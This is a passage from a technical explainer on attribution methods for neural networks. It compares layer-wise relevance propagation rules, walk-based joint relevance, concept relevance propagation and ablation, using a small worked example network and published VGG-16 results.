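The other rules change the fraction of R_j that goes to input i. In the formulas below, z_ij⁺ is the contribution if it is positive and zero otherwise, z_ij⁻ is the contribution if it is negative and zero otherwise, and z_j⁺ and z_j⁻ are their sums over all inputs.

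| Rule | Fraction of R_j that goes to input i |
|---|---|
| LRP-0 | z_ij / z_j |
| Epsilon | z_ij / (z_j + ε), or z_ij / (z_j − ε) if z_j is negative |
| Gamma | (z_ij + γ·z_ij⁺) / (z_j + γ·z_j⁺) |
| Alpha-beta | α·z_ij⁺ / z_j⁺ − β·z_ij⁻ / z_j⁻, with α − β = 1 |
| z-plus | z_ij⁺ / z_j⁺ |

The epsilon rule prevents division by numbers close to zero. In a ReLU network, it mainly reduces the relevance that weakly active neurons pass on. With ε = 1, a neuron whose weighted sum is 10 passes on 91% of its relevance, and one whose sum is 0.1 passes on 9%. The rest disappears, so the scores no longer add up to the logit.

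The gamma rule multiplies positive contributions by 1 + γ before dividing, which gives them more of the relevance without discarding the negative ones. Setting γ to zero gives LRP-0, and the scores approach those of z-plus as γ grows.

The z-plus rule discards negative contributions. If the logit is positive, no score can be negative, so scores cannot cancel. On the image (1, 2), the rule uses the positive-only shares from earlier, so h1 gets 6/7 of the logit, or 30/7, the output bias gets the remaining 1/7, or 5/7, and h2 gets nothing. The positive contributions to h1 are 2 from each input, so each input gets 15/7.

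The alpha-beta rule handles positive and negative contributions separately. With the common setting α = 2 and β = 1, a neuron with relevance R distributes 2R among the positive contributions and −R among the negative ones. Setting α = 1 and β = 0 gives the z-plus rule.

| Rule | h1 | h2 | x1 | x2 | Bias terms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 6 | −2 | 5 | 2 | −2 | 5 |
| Epsilon (ε = 1) | 5 | −1.67 | 3.06 | 1.39 | −0.97 | 3.47 |
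| Gamma (γ = 1) | 5 | −0.83 | 3.02 | 2.19 | −0.21 | 5 |
| Alpha-beta (2, 1) | 8.57 | −5 | 13.57 | 1.90 | −10.48 | 5 |
| z-plus | 4.29 | 0 | 2.14 | 2.14 | 0.71 | 5 |

The total covers the inputs and bias terms. The alpha-beta scores are so large because each neuron can pass back up to three times its relevance in absolute value, and this compounds from layer to layer. The rule also fails to conserve relevance at a neuron with no negative contributions. In Gibaru and Nyiri's example, a neuron with a relevance of 12 receives only positive contributions, and the usual alpha-beta rule sends 24 back to its inputs. Their corrected version uses the z-plus rule at such neurons.

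Rescaling h1 by 10, as before, changes only the epsilon rule's scores. The other scores are unaffected because all the contributions inside h1 grow by the same factor, so their proportions don't change.

Researchers often use different rules in different layers. In one experiment on VGG-16, *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) uses the gamma rule in the convolutional layers, with γ ranging from 1 down to 0.01, and LRP-0 in the fully connected layers. The first layer often needs a special rule because preprocessing can make pixel values negative. The usual rule measures each pixel from its lowest possible value if its weight is positive and from its highest if its weight is negative. Every contribution is then zero or positive, and even a black pixel can get relevance.

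### Deep Taylor decomposition

In 2017, Grégoire Montavon and colleagues proposed deep Taylor decomposition as a justification for the proportions in these rules, which look arbitrary. *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework* (Xiong, Schnake and colleagues, 2026) still cites the decomposition as the mathematical basis of LRP.

The method treats a neuron's relevance as a function of its inputs and finds a nearby root point, where that function is zero. A first-order Taylor expansion around the root point then divides the relevance among the inputs, giving each one its weight times its distance from the root point.

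Suppose the relevance of h1 equals its activation, 2·x1 + x2 − 1, which is 3 on the image (1, 2). Shrinking both inputs by three-quarters gives the root point (0.25, 0.5). Then x1 gets 2 · 0.75 = 1.5 and x2 gets 1 · 1.5 = 1.5, which is the equal split of the z-plus rule. The closest root point is (−0.2, 1.4), which gives 2.4 to x1 and 0.6 to x2, in proportion to the squares of their weights. But pixel values can't be negative if black is 0, and ReLU activations can't be negative either. The z-plus root point avoids this problem by only shrinking inputs towards zero.

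Each neuron has its own root point, which is in effect a baseline. LRP users don't have to choose a baseline image, but on this account the rule they choose determines the root points.

Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018), in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, object to the assumption that a neuron's relevance equals its activation, which they say holds only at the last layer. In the small network, h1 has an activation of 3 and a z-plus relevance of 4.29, while h2 has an activation of 2 and a relevance of 0. The derivation would also work if relevance were a constant multiple of activation, but h1's relevance is 1.43 times its activation on the image (1, 2) and 2 times its activation on (4, 2). Gu and colleagues also prove that, if relevance is assumed to equal activation, including the higher-order terms of the Taylor series gives the same rules. The weakness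 is therefore in the assumption rather than the first-order approximation.

### Relevance as the flow closest to a reference

Gibaru and Nyiri offer a different justification, which doesn't require relevance to equal activation. They treat relevance as a flow through the network. The full logit enters at the chosen output, nothing enters at the other outputs, and each hidden neuron must pass on exactly what it receives. Many flows meet these conditions, so they look for the one whose splits are closest to a set of reference proportions taken from the forward pass. They measure closeness by relative entropy, which is zero when two sets of proportions are identical and positive otherwise.

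Exactly one flow provably has a relative entropy of zero with respect to the reference. That flow is LRP-0 if the reference consists of the signed contributions, z-plus if it uses only the positive contributions, and alpha-beta if it weights the positive and negative contributions separately.

The theorem is a modest result. The minimum is always zero, so the minimizing flow splits every neuron's relevance in the reference proportions, as LRP already did. Gibaru and Nyiri acknowledge that the theorem doesn't show which reference to use or guarantee faithful scores. But it makes conservation an explicit condition, which is how they found the fault in the alpha-beta rule.

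Their framework also leads to a new method, Sinkhorn relevance propagation, which compares the flow with the reference on every connection instead of comparing proportions at each neuron. Suppose an input contributes 1 to each of two hidden neurons, which contribute 4 and 1 to a logit of 5. LRP splits the logit using only the last layer, so it gives the hidden neurons 4 and 1. Sinkhorn propagation also uses the first layer and gives them 3.33 and 1.67. But these scores, like weight size, depend on how each neuron is scaled. Rescaling the first hidden neuron by 9 raises its relevance from 3.33 to 4.29.

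### Comparing the rules on VGG-16

Gibaru and Nyiri compared six rules on VGG-16 with its standard ImageNet weights: LRP-0, z-plus, the corrected alpha-beta rule, two versions of Sinkhorn propagation (one with only positive contributions and one with signed contributions), and a rule that depends on each neuron's activity. This last rule divides the neuron's activation by the largest activation in its layer, gives that fraction of the relevance to the positive contributions, and gives the rest to the negative ones without reversing its sign.

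They measured four main properties:

- **Bias share** is the part of the predicted class's logit that goes to bias terms instead of pixels, averaged over 200 photographs from Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet.
- **Faithfulness** comes from blurring patches of 16 × 16 pixels in the same photographs, once starting with the most relevant patches and once starting with the least relevant. The score, called ABPC, is the area between the two curves that track the classifier's output. Higher is better.
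- **Localisation** is the fraction of the absolute relevance that falls on the animal in 200 photographs of cats and dogs.
- **Class correlation** is the rank correlation between the absolute pixel scores for the top two classes, on 50 more Imagenette photographs. A value of 1 means that both classes rank the pixels in the same order.

| Rule | Bias share | ABPC | Localisation | Class correlation | Seconds per image |
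|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 92% | 0.053 | 0.736 | 0.76 | 0.11 |
| z-plus | 16% | 0.431 | 0.816 | 1.00 | 0.16 |
| Alpha-beta (2, 1), corrected | 32% | 0.431 | 0.855 | 1.00 | 0.26 |
| Activity-weighted | 10% | 0.419 | 0.785 | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| Sinkhorn, positive | 9% | 0.329 | 0.642 | 1.00 | 22 |
| Sinkhorn, signed | 40% | 0.427 | 0.820 | 1.00 | 93 |
| Random scores | – | −0.001 | 0.577 | – | – |

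All six rules conserved the logit to within rounding error. Z-plus and alpha-beta tied for first on faithfulness, while LRP-0 barely beat random scores. Alpha-beta was best at localisation. The Sinkhorn rules took over a hundred times as long as z-plus and were no more faithful.

LRP-0 does badly partly because its pixel scores alternate between positive and negative. Half of its pixel relevance is negative, and the two halves nearly cancel, so 92% of the logit is attributed to the bias terms (though that doesn't mean the bias terms decided the classification). The faithfulness test ranks patches by their summed scores, so it penalises this alternation heavily. The localisation test uses absolute values, and on that test LRP-0 scores well above random and ahead of the positive Sinkhorn rule. Its scores therefore contain information about where the animal is, though summing them over patches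 hides most of it.

Binder and colleagues, some of whom had helped develop LRP, found a similar advantage for the modified rules. They blurred the 30 highest-scoring patches in each of 1,000 ImageNet images, using three newer networks, including ResNet-50. Several LRP variants clearly beat the plain gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients.

A test by Gu and colleagues was less favourable. In each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, they replaced only the 9 × 9 patch around the highest-scoring pixel with average pixel values. VGG16's output for the true class fell by 0.371 with z-plus, 0.376 with the plain gradient and 0.081 with a random position. The advantage of z-plus may therefore lie in outlining the whole object rather than in finding its most important point.

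All of these tests change pixels, so they are weak evidence of which rule is best for scoring neurons. In the last hidden layer, the LRP-0 scores are the neurons' contributions, which match the effects of removing them, while the z-plus scores do not match these effects. LRP-0 is therefore the better rule for choosing which neurons to remove near the output, even though it does poorly in the pixel tests.

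### Do the scores depend on the class?

Every rule in the table except LRP-0 has a class correlation of 1.00, which is a serious problem. If the pixel ranking is the same for "cat" and "dog", it can't explain why the classifier chose "cat".

This happens in the small network. The second class from earlier has logit y′ = 2·h1 − 3, which is 3 on the image (1, 2). Only h1 contributes positively to it, so z-plus gives h1 all of the relevance, and x1 and x2 get 1.5 each. They got 2.14 each for the first class, so the split between the pixels is equal for both classes. LRP-0 gives them 5 and 2 for the first class but 4 and 4 for the second, because h2 lowers the first logit and has no effect on the second. The z-plus rule discards that difference at the first step by ignoring negative contributions.

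Gu and colleagues had noticed the problem in 2018. On AlexNet, VGG16 and GoogLeNet, their LRP maps were almost identical for the top three classes, and even for ten classes chosen at random from the top hundred. They attributed this to the pattern of active ReLUs and inputs selected by max-pooling, which is the same whichever class LRP explains. This can't be the whole explanation, because LRP-0 uses the same pattern and its scores vary with the class.

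*When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) shows that z-plus averages away differences in relevance because every layer splits relevance in positive proportions. Suppose that in every layer neuron A sends 70% of its relevance to the first neuron below and 30% to the second, while neuron B sends 40% and 60%. One layer down, the first neuron receives 70% of the relevance if it all starts on A and 40% if it all starts on B, a difference of 30 percentage points. The difference shrinks to 9 points after two layers and about 0.2 after five. Negative proportions can prevent this. If A sends 120% and −20%, and B sends −40% and 140%, the difference grows by 60% at each layer.

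Sixt and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, a long product of such positive layers turns every starting point into the same pattern, up to scale. They tested this on VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small six-layer network by propagating two random sets of relevance scores back from the last layer. With z-plus, the two resulting patterns became almost identical, with a median cosine similarity above 0.999999 even in the small network. Alpha-beta with the usual setting of 2 and 1 also converged. A setting of 5 and 4 converged less on VGG-16, but settings large enough to prevent convergence gave noisy maps. LRP-0 and DeepLIFT did not converge.

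The result applies to hidden neurons as well as pixels, because the patterns grow more alike at each layer. A z-plus score for a neuron in an early layer shows how strongly it feeds the network's active features, but gives almost no information about which class the neuron supports.

Sixt and colleagues suggest that few people noticed the problem because the standard datasets have one main object per image. They add that it may matter little in some applications, such as looking for signs of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, where the images contain little conflicting evidence. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) proposes reading these maps as showing which input information the network used, rather than as scores for the inputs. That reading fits the evidence, but it means abandoning the original claim that the numbers divide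 one class's logit among the inputs.

### Replies to the objection

Sixt and colleagues also replaced the network's trained weights with random ones, starting from the last layer, and found that z-plus maps hardly changed. Binder and colleagues reply that this is a poor way to rank methods. Any map that changes a lot scores well, so pure noise gets nearly the best possible score, and gradient maps benefit from being noisy. Some similarity is also correct, because if the early layers don't respond to part of an image, no later layer can use it, whether trained or random. Strongly active neurons also tend to stay influential after the weights are randomized. When one group of activations is at least ten times as large as another group with the same number of neurons, random weights give the weaker group the larger positive total no more than about 3% of the time.

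These are good arguments against ranking methods by randomisation tests, but they don't apply to the objection about classes, because comparing the maps for two classes of the same trained network involves no random weights. Shared early layers would explain some overlap between the two maps, but LRP-0 uses the same layers and its correlation is 0.76, not 1.00.

Another reply is to use LRP-0 in the fully connected layers and alpha-beta or z-plus only in the convolutional ones. Sixt and colleagues found that this helps on VGG-16, which has three fully connected layers, because the class can then change how much relevance each region of the image gets, though not the detail within each region. On ResNet-50, which has one fully connected layer, the convergence remained.

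### Contrastive starting points

Gu and colleagues proposed contrastive LRP, which runs the backward pass twice, starting once from the target class and once from an artificial opposite class. It then subtracts the second set of scores from the first and sets negative pixel scores to zero. They built the opposite class either by spreading the target's logit evenly over all the other classes or by reversing the signs of the target's output weights.

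In the small network, with z-plus and y′ as the only other class, spreading the logit fails because starting with 5 at y′ gives each pixel 2.5, more than the 2.14 it gets for y, so both final scores are zero. Reversing the signs, including that of the output bias, works better. The only positive contribution then comes from h2, so it gets all 5 in the second pass. After subtraction, h1 has 4.29 and h2 has −5, which correctly shows that h2 counts against the class.

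On photographs containing both zebras and elephants, both versions highlighted the right animal for each class, while ordinary LRP highlighted both animals every time. The two versions were also much better at placing their highest scores inside the labelled object. In the patch-replacement test on VGG16, the drop in output was only slightly larger, at 0.384 and 0.391 compared with 0.371 for ordinary LRP. On AlexNet, the drops were 0.209 and 0.203, compared with 0.162.

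Sixt and colleagues reply that subtraction does not remove the underlying convergence, since it keeps only the small difference between two nearly identical patterns. Contrastive scores can also credit the wrong input. *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2019) gives an example in which this happens because the penalties from two other classes cancel the relevance of the neuron that mattered. It proposes starting instead from the gradient of the softmax, which penalises each of the other classes in proportion to its probability.

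The contrastive method can also start from a hidden neuron, to show what activated it. Gu and colleagues tried this on eight active neurons in VGG16's first fully connected layer, using a photograph of a toyshop. Ordinary LRP produced nearly the same map for all eight. With reversed weights, the maps highlighted different toys, such as a lion for one neuron and a gorilla for another. Replacing the highest-scoring patch in a neuron's map usually lowered that neuron's activation more than the others', so the maps reflected real differences between the neurons. However, two of the eight had the same map, and Gu and colleagues report that many other active neurons also shared maps.

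## Relevance of groups of neurons across layers

LRP gives every neuron a score, but the scores don't show which neurons work together. Suppose a network has two neurons, A and B, in one hidden layer and two more, C and D, in the next, and each has a relevance of 50% of the logit. A may feed only C while B feeds only D, or A and B may each feed C and D equally. The four scores are the same in both cases, but the relevance that flows through both A and C is 50% of the logit in the first case and 25% in the second.

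### Walks

A walk is a route through the network that visits one neuron per layer, from an input to the logit. Thomas Schnake and colleagues introduced relevance scores for walks in *Higher-Order Explanations of Graph Neural Networks via Relevant Walks* (2020). Graph neural networks process structures such as molecules, whose properties often depend on groups of atoms rather than single atoms.

The relevance of a walk is a product of shares. If R(a | b) is the fraction of neuron b's relevance that the chosen LRP rule passes back to neuron a, a walk through neurons n_0, n_1, …, n_L has the relevance

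R(n_0, …, n_L) = R(n_0 | n_1) · R(n_1 | n_2) · … · R(n_(L−1) | n_L) · R(n_L)

where R(n_L) is 1 for the class whose logit we want to explain. In the small network on the image (1, 2), h1 contributes 6 to the logit of 5, and x1 contributes 2 to the sum of 3 inside h1. With LRP-0, the walk from x1 through h1 to y therefore has a relevance of 2/3 · 6/5 = 80%. The table gives the relevance of every walk as a share of the logit, with bias terms counted as inputs.

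| | From x1 | From x2 | From bias terms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through h1 | 80% | 80% | −40% | 120% |
| Through h2 | 20% | −40% | −20% | −40% |
| Directly to y | – | – | 20% | 20% |
| Total | 100% | 40% | −40% | 100% |

A neuron's relevance is the sum of the relevances of all the walks through it. For h1, this is 120% of 5, or 6, the same as its LRP-0 score. The totals in the table's margins are the ordinary LRP scores, and the cells inside the table give information that those scores don't.

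### The normalised relevance measure

Xiong and colleagues used walks to define a general method for scoring groups of neurons, the normalised relevance measure. It requires that the relevances of all walks add up to one, and that the relevance of two disjoint sets of walks together is the sum of their separate relevances. Probabilities follow the same rules, but relevances can also be negative.

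The joint relevance of a group of neurons from several layers is the total relevance of the walks that pass through the group in each of those layers. A group can include many neurons from one layer, such as a whole channel, and a walk then only has to pass through one of them. In the small network, only one walk passes through both x1 and h1, so their joint relevance is the relevance of that walk, 80%.

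The conditional relevance of one neuron given another is their joint relevance divided by the relevance of the given neuron. The conditional relevance of x1 given h1 is 80/120, so x1 accounts for 67% of h1's relevance. The conditional relevance of h1 given x1 is 80/100, so 80% of x1's relevance passes through h1. Unlike probabilities, conditional relevances can exceed 100% or be negative. For x2, the same calculation gives 80/40 = 200% through h1 and −40/40 = −100% through h2.

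Xiong and colleagues also allow bias terms to be left out, so that the remaining contributions to each neuron share all its relevance. In the small network, leaving out the biases lowers the joint relevance of x1 and h1 only from 80% to 75%, but it changes the total for x2 from 40% to −25%.

Adding up walks one at a time quickly becomes impractical. One tested network, with 784 input pixels and hidden layers of 256 and 128 neurons, has about 25.7 million walks to each logit. Message passing avoids listing them. It runs LRP's ordinary backward pass, starting with a relevance of 1 at the chosen logit, but in each layer that contains members of the group, it sets the relevance of all other neurons to zero before continuing. The pass stops at the group's lowest layer, where the members' relevances add up to the joint relevance.

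This works because a neuron splits its relevance in the same proportions however that relevance reached it. The relevance of walks that meet at a neuron can therefore be summed there and passed on as one value. The calculation uses each connection once, and this network has only about 234,000 connections to a given logit. *Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing* (Xiong, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) had already used the technique to score parts of a graph, which reduced the computation from exponential to linear in the number of layers.

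Finding the most relevant group is a separate problem. Picking the most relevant channel in one layer, and then the channel below that receives most of its relevance, can miss the most relevant pair. For example, if the top channel has 40% of the relevance and splits it equally among four channels, this method finds a pair with 10%. It misses a pair with 30% if another channel has 30% and passes all of it to one channel below. For single walks, *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (Xiong, Schnake et al., 2023) describes a search that finds the most relevant neuron-level walks exactly, in polynomial time.

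### Comparing layers

Normalisation means dividing the shares that a neuron passes back by their total, so that it passes back all the relevance it received. Every layer then has a total relevance of one, so a score of 10% in any layer means a tenth of the logit. The method also works for networks with skip connections, such as ResNets, once we add dummy neurons that copy values through the skipped layers.

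Xiong and colleagues used a recurrent network to show why normalisation is needed. The network reads a sequence one step at a time, updating a hidden state of 16 numbers. Each sequence had 100 steps, and the input was the same at every step except step 80, where one of two other values determined the class. The trained network classified every sequence correctly, so nearly all the relevance should go to step 80.

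The experiment used the alpha-beta rule with α = 1.5 and β = 0, under which a neuron passes back 1.5 times the relevance it receives. Without normalisation, relevance exploded at the early steps, which are furthest from the output, because a factor of 1.5 compounded over 80 steps is more than 100 trillion. With normalisation, step 80 had by far the highest score.

The test is somewhat artificial, because the usual alpha-beta settings have α − β = 1 to prevent this growth. It shows that scores from different layers are comparable only if relevance is conserved, but most LRP rules conserve it at least approximately.

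Even after normalisation, joint relevance isn't comparable between groups of different sizes. If no share is negative, adding a neuron from another layer to a group can't raise its joint relevance, just as adding a condition can't raise a joint probability. Xiong and colleagues therefore also define an additive relevance, for which they divide each walk's relevance equally among its neurons and add up the group's parts. In their example images, additive relevance was much less sensitive than joint relevance to the choice of group.

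Every walk has the same number of neurons, so a group's additive relevance is just the sum of its members' ordinary relevances divided by that number. It contains no information about which neurons work together, so it can't be used to find circuits, meaning groups of neurons that carry out a task together. Xiong and colleagues suggest, however, that it could help to divide a logit among circuits.

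### Testing joint relevance against removal

To check joint relevance, Xiong and colleagues compared it with the effects of removing neurons. For groups A and B in two different layers, they define the joint contribution as

C = f(nothing removed) − f(A removed) − f(B removed) + f(both removed)

where f is the logit. For x1 and h1 on the image (1, 2), the four logits are 5, 0, −1 and −2, so C = 5 − 0 + 1 − 2 = 4. This is 80% of the logit, the same as the joint relevance.

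Plain occlusion, one of the methods they compared, removes both groups at once and measures the drop in the logit. For x1 and h1, the drop is 5 − (−2) = 7. This is the relevance of all walks through x1 or h1 or both (5 + 6 − 4 = 7), whereas the joint contribution covers only walks through both. Occlusion was therefore at a disadvantage in the test, which measures an interaction that occlusion was not designed to estimate.

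Of the other two baselines, one adds up the ordinary LRP scores of the two groups and the other adds up their activations. The table shows each method's correlation with the joint contribution, averaged over the MNIST test set for the fully connected network and over 100 ImageNet images for VGG16.

| Method | MNIST, two hidden layers | MNIST, pixels and two hidden layers | VGG16 channels | VGG16 clusters |
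|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint relevance | 0.947 | 0.447 | 0.528 | 0.399 |
| Sum of LRP scores | 0.457 | 0.010 | 0.0005 | 0.332 |
| Occlusion | 0.196 | 0.008 | 0.043 | 0.344 |
| Sum of activations | 0.151 | 0.006 | 0.0005 | 0.162 |

The correlation of 0.947 on MNIST is less impressive than it looks. The experiment used LRP-0, and the second hidden layer feeds the logit directly. Suppose A is a neuron in the first hidden layer and B is one in the second. Removing A changes the sum inside B by exactly A's contribution, so as long as B stays on, the pair's joint contribution is A's activation times the weight from A to B times the weight from B to the logit. If we count bias terms, LRP-0 gives the pair exactly this amount. The LRP-0 relevance and the joint contribution can then differ only where removing A switches B on or off, so a high correlation is close to guaranteed.

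Adding a pixel increases the number of logits in the joint contribution from four to eight and creates more ways for a removal to switch a ReLU on or off. This probably explains much of the drop to 0.447.

The VGG16 channel result is better evidence because the channels come from the last two convolutional layers, which are followed by three fully connected layers, and the researchers used the z-plus rule for convolutions. A correlation of 0.528 across pairs of channels means joint relevance captures a good deal of the real interaction. However, all three baselines are weak. A stronger baseline would be the product of the two channels' LRP scores, which is the joint relevance we would expect if relevance flowed between the layers without preferred pairings. Xiong and colleagues don't report this comparison, so it's unclear how much of the advantage comes from tracing connections between channels.

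The last column shows results for pairs of clusters, one from an early layer and one from a late layer. Each layer's image positions were grouped into eight clusters with similar activations. Joint relevance beat occlusion by only 0.055, even though occlusion measures the wrong quantity.

The evidence for the most relevant pair of channels came from the head of a bird, the fins of whales and the body of a tench, in one photograph each. In a photograph of two goldfish, the first and third most relevant pairs of clusters covered the upper and lower fish, while the second and fourth covered the background. Ordinary LRP merges these regions into one heatmap.

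### Which pixels feed a channel

*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) introduced concept relevance propagation, which traces one channel's relevance back to the image. The method runs LRP from the logit down to the channel's layer, sets the relevance of every other channel in that layer to zero, and then continues to the pixels. The heatmap shows which pixels contribute to that channel's part of the logit. In the small network, doing this for h1 gives the values in its row of the table of walks, 80% from each pixel and −40% from the bias term.

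Propagating a channel's relevance back just one layer shows which channels it depends on. Achtibat and colleagues used a photograph of a bee-eater to do this for a VGG-16 channel that seemed to respond to animals on branches. Its relevance came mainly from channels for horizontal wood and colourful feathers.

To interpret a channel, they look at the images on which it has the highest relevance for a class, rather than the highest activation. This matters because channels with similar activations can have opposite effects. In one VGG-16 network, four channels responded to buttons. For a photograph of a remote control, the two that responded mainly to round buttons had positive relevance for the correct class, and one that responded mainly to keyboard keys had negative relevance. For a laptop, these signs were nearly reversed.

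Another difficulty is that a test of one channel may find nothing because similar channels carry the same information. *Localizing Predictive Concepts Encoded in Neural Representations via Hierarchical Testing* (2026) addresses this by grouping units with correlated scores into a tree. It tests whether each group carries information about the target beyond the rest of the layer, starting with the largest groups and limiting the overall risk of a false positive. The paper applies this method to a network that processes DNA, so its value for image classifiers is still unknown.

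Achtibat and colleagues also used channel relevance to investigate a watermark. When a VGG-16 network classified a photograph of a safe, relevance was high in a band containing the watermark, so they ranked channels by how much of their relevance came from that band. They set the top 20 to zero, one after another, and found that these channels supported the classification but weren't essential to it. One of them was also highly relevant for whistles, mops and can openers, whose photographs often had similar watermarks. But the network used the same channel to detect a puma's whiskers and the threads of a spider's web, so deleting it could harm correct classifications.

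In a user study, people judged whether a black border had influenced a classifier's prediction. With concept relevance propagation and example images, they recognised 89% of the cases where the border mattered and 73% of those where it didn't. The figures were 75% and 53% with Grad-CAM, and 54% and 50% with integrated gradients, where guessing would give 50%. Each method had only 25 participants. The other methods came without example images, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from the relevance scores and how much from the examples. Participants rated the concept explanations the least clear, although they did best with them.

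### Which channels carry a region

The reverse problem is to find the channels that carry the evidence from a chosen part of the image, such as a dog's head. In the table of walks, this means reading a column instead of a row. In the column for x2, h1 carries 80% and h2 carries −40%, so this pixel supports the class through h1 and counts against it through h2.

Gibaru and Nyiri call this quantity region relevance. It is a neuron's relevance multiplied by the fraction of it that comes from the region. For x2, h1 has a relevance of 6 and a fraction of 2/3, which gives 4, and h2 has a relevance of −2 and a fraction of 1, which gives −2. A channel's score is the sum of these values over all its positions.

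Achtibat and colleagues had calculated the same quantity in their watermark analysis by adding up a channel's heatmap inside the region. That takes a separate backward pass for each channel, or 512 passes for a typical late layer of VGG-16. Gibaru and Nyiri's method computes the fractions for all channels in a single forward pass. It assigns 1 to pixels inside the region and 0 to all others, then averages these values from layer to layer, weighted by the LRP shares.

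They applied it to VGG-16 on 200 photographs of pets, 63 of cats and 137 of dogs, with annotations that separate the head, the body and the background. They selected these from 581 photographs, leaving out those where cropping cut into the head, the head or body was too small, or the network didn't predict a cat or dog. The table gives the median shares for the last convolutional layer under the z-plus rule and the activity-weighted rule described earlier. Because these are medians, the columns need not add up to 100%.

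| Region | Share of image area | Share of logit, z-plus | Share of logit, activity-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 21% | 42% | 42% |
| Body | 26% | 22% | 25% |
| Background | 49% | 18% | 23% |
| Bias terms | – | 17% | 9% |

With z-plus, the head received 2.5 times as much pixel relevance per unit of area as the body, and it received more than the body on 198 of the 200 photographs. Half of the head's share of the logit passed through just 24 of the layer's 512 channels, compared with 65 of 512 in an earlier layer. Only three of the ten leading channels for the head were also among the ten leading for the body.

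The ten leading channels for the head drew 76% of their evidence from it, while the head held 51% of pixel relevance overall. Some of that gap comes from selection, since choosing channels by how much head evidence they carry favours channels that specialise in heads. Gibaru and Nyiri don't report how many channels carry half of the entire logit. If that number is close to 24, the head's evidence is no more concentrated than the rest.

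The choice of rules is a bigger limitation because, as reported earlier, both rules rank the pixels almost identically for the network's top two classes. These shares therefore don't show what distinguishes a beagle from a basset hound.

Gibaru and Nyiri say that the shares are not a causal test of the channels. A causal test would remove the 24 channels and compare the fall in the logit with the effect of removing 24 other equally active channels.

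## Scoring by removal: ablation and Shapley values

Ablation scores a part of a network by the change in output when that part is removed. The part can be a single weight, as in the experiments by Chen and colleagues, or a whole neuron or channel. Ablating a neuron fixes its activation at a value that doesn't depend on the image, and ablating a channel does the same at every image position.

Ablation needs no rule for passing credit backwards through the layers. But its scores depend heavily on how the experimenter removes a weight or neuron and what they measure afterwards.

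### Zero, the mean or another image's value

Suppose the dataset consists of the images (1, 2) and (4, 2), on which h1 is 3 and 9 respectively. Zero ablation sets h1 to 0. Mean ablation sets h1 to its average over the dataset, which is 6. Resample ablation sets h1 to its value on another image.

| Replacement for h1 | Fall in logit on (1, 2) | Fall in logit on (4, 2) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
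| Zero | 6 | 18 | 12 |
| Mean | −6 | 6 | 0 |
| Value from the other image | −12 | 12 | 0 |

On the image (1, 2), zero ablation gives h1 a positive score for the class, while mean ablation gives it a negative one. Both are correct, because h1 raises the logit on this image, but by less than it does on average. At the last hidden layer, the logit is linear in the activations, so the average fall in the logit under mean ablation is zero for every neuron. Using mean ablation to score these neurons over a whole dataset therefore requires averaging the absolute changes, or measuring accuracy or loss instead.

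The choice of replacement value also matters in real networks. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, removed more and more channels from convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, and found that setting them to zero did much less damage than setting them to their means. Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, prefer the mean because it preserves the average signal that the next layer receives. Zero may have done less damage in the CIFAR-10 networks because ReLU channels are often at zero anyway, so later layers may work better with a zero than with a constant mean.

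Removing a neuron can have an obvious effect on the logit without changing accuracy. In the earlier example with a second class, removing h1 lowers both logits equally, so the prediction never changes.

Ablation measures how much the trained network relies on a part, provided the network isn't retrained after the part is removed. If it is retrained, ablation measures whether the other parts can learn to do without the removed one, which is more relevant to pruning. The ablation studies below don't retrain the network.

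### Do class-selective units matter more?

Some units respond mainly to one class, and researchers who visualise networks have often singled them out. Morcos and colleagues tested whether these units are especially important. They measured a unit's class selectivity as

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is its average activation for the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average for all other classes. A unit that averages 3 on cats and 1 on everything else has a selectivity of 0.5. A unit that responds only to cats has a selectivity of 1.

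Morcos and colleagues set units to zero one at a time and recorded the rise in test loss. In a fully connected network on MNIST, the rank correlation between selectivity and this rise was only 0.095. In an 11-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so removing the more selective channels tended to do less damage. In a 50-layer ResNet on ImageNet, removing selective channels again did no more damage than removing others. They warned that studying highly selective units may be a misleading way to understand a network.

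Some of the negative correlation may come from depth, because selectivity rises in later layers while removing early channels does more damage. Most of the correlation came from the early layers, and within later layers selectivity and damage were unrelated.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, repeated the experiment but measured accuracy for each class separately. One unit in an AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. Removing any single unit lowered overall accuracy by less than 1%, yet removing any one of more than half the units in the last convolutional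 layer lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points.

The two studies are compatible. A loss of 50 points on one class out of 365 lowers overall accuracy by only 0.14 points, and small gains on other classes can offset even that. Removing a selective unit tends to hurt a few classes badly, while removing a less selective unit can hurt many classes slightly and so reduce overall accuracy more. Zhou and colleagues found that removing more selective units caused smaller overall losses but larger losses on the worst-affected class.

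The largest of 365 noisy losses will usually be above zero by chance. As a control, Zhou and colleagues removed random directions, each a mixture of all the units in a layer. This hurt the worst-affected class less than removing single units did, so chance alone can't explain the result.

### Removing the units behind a class

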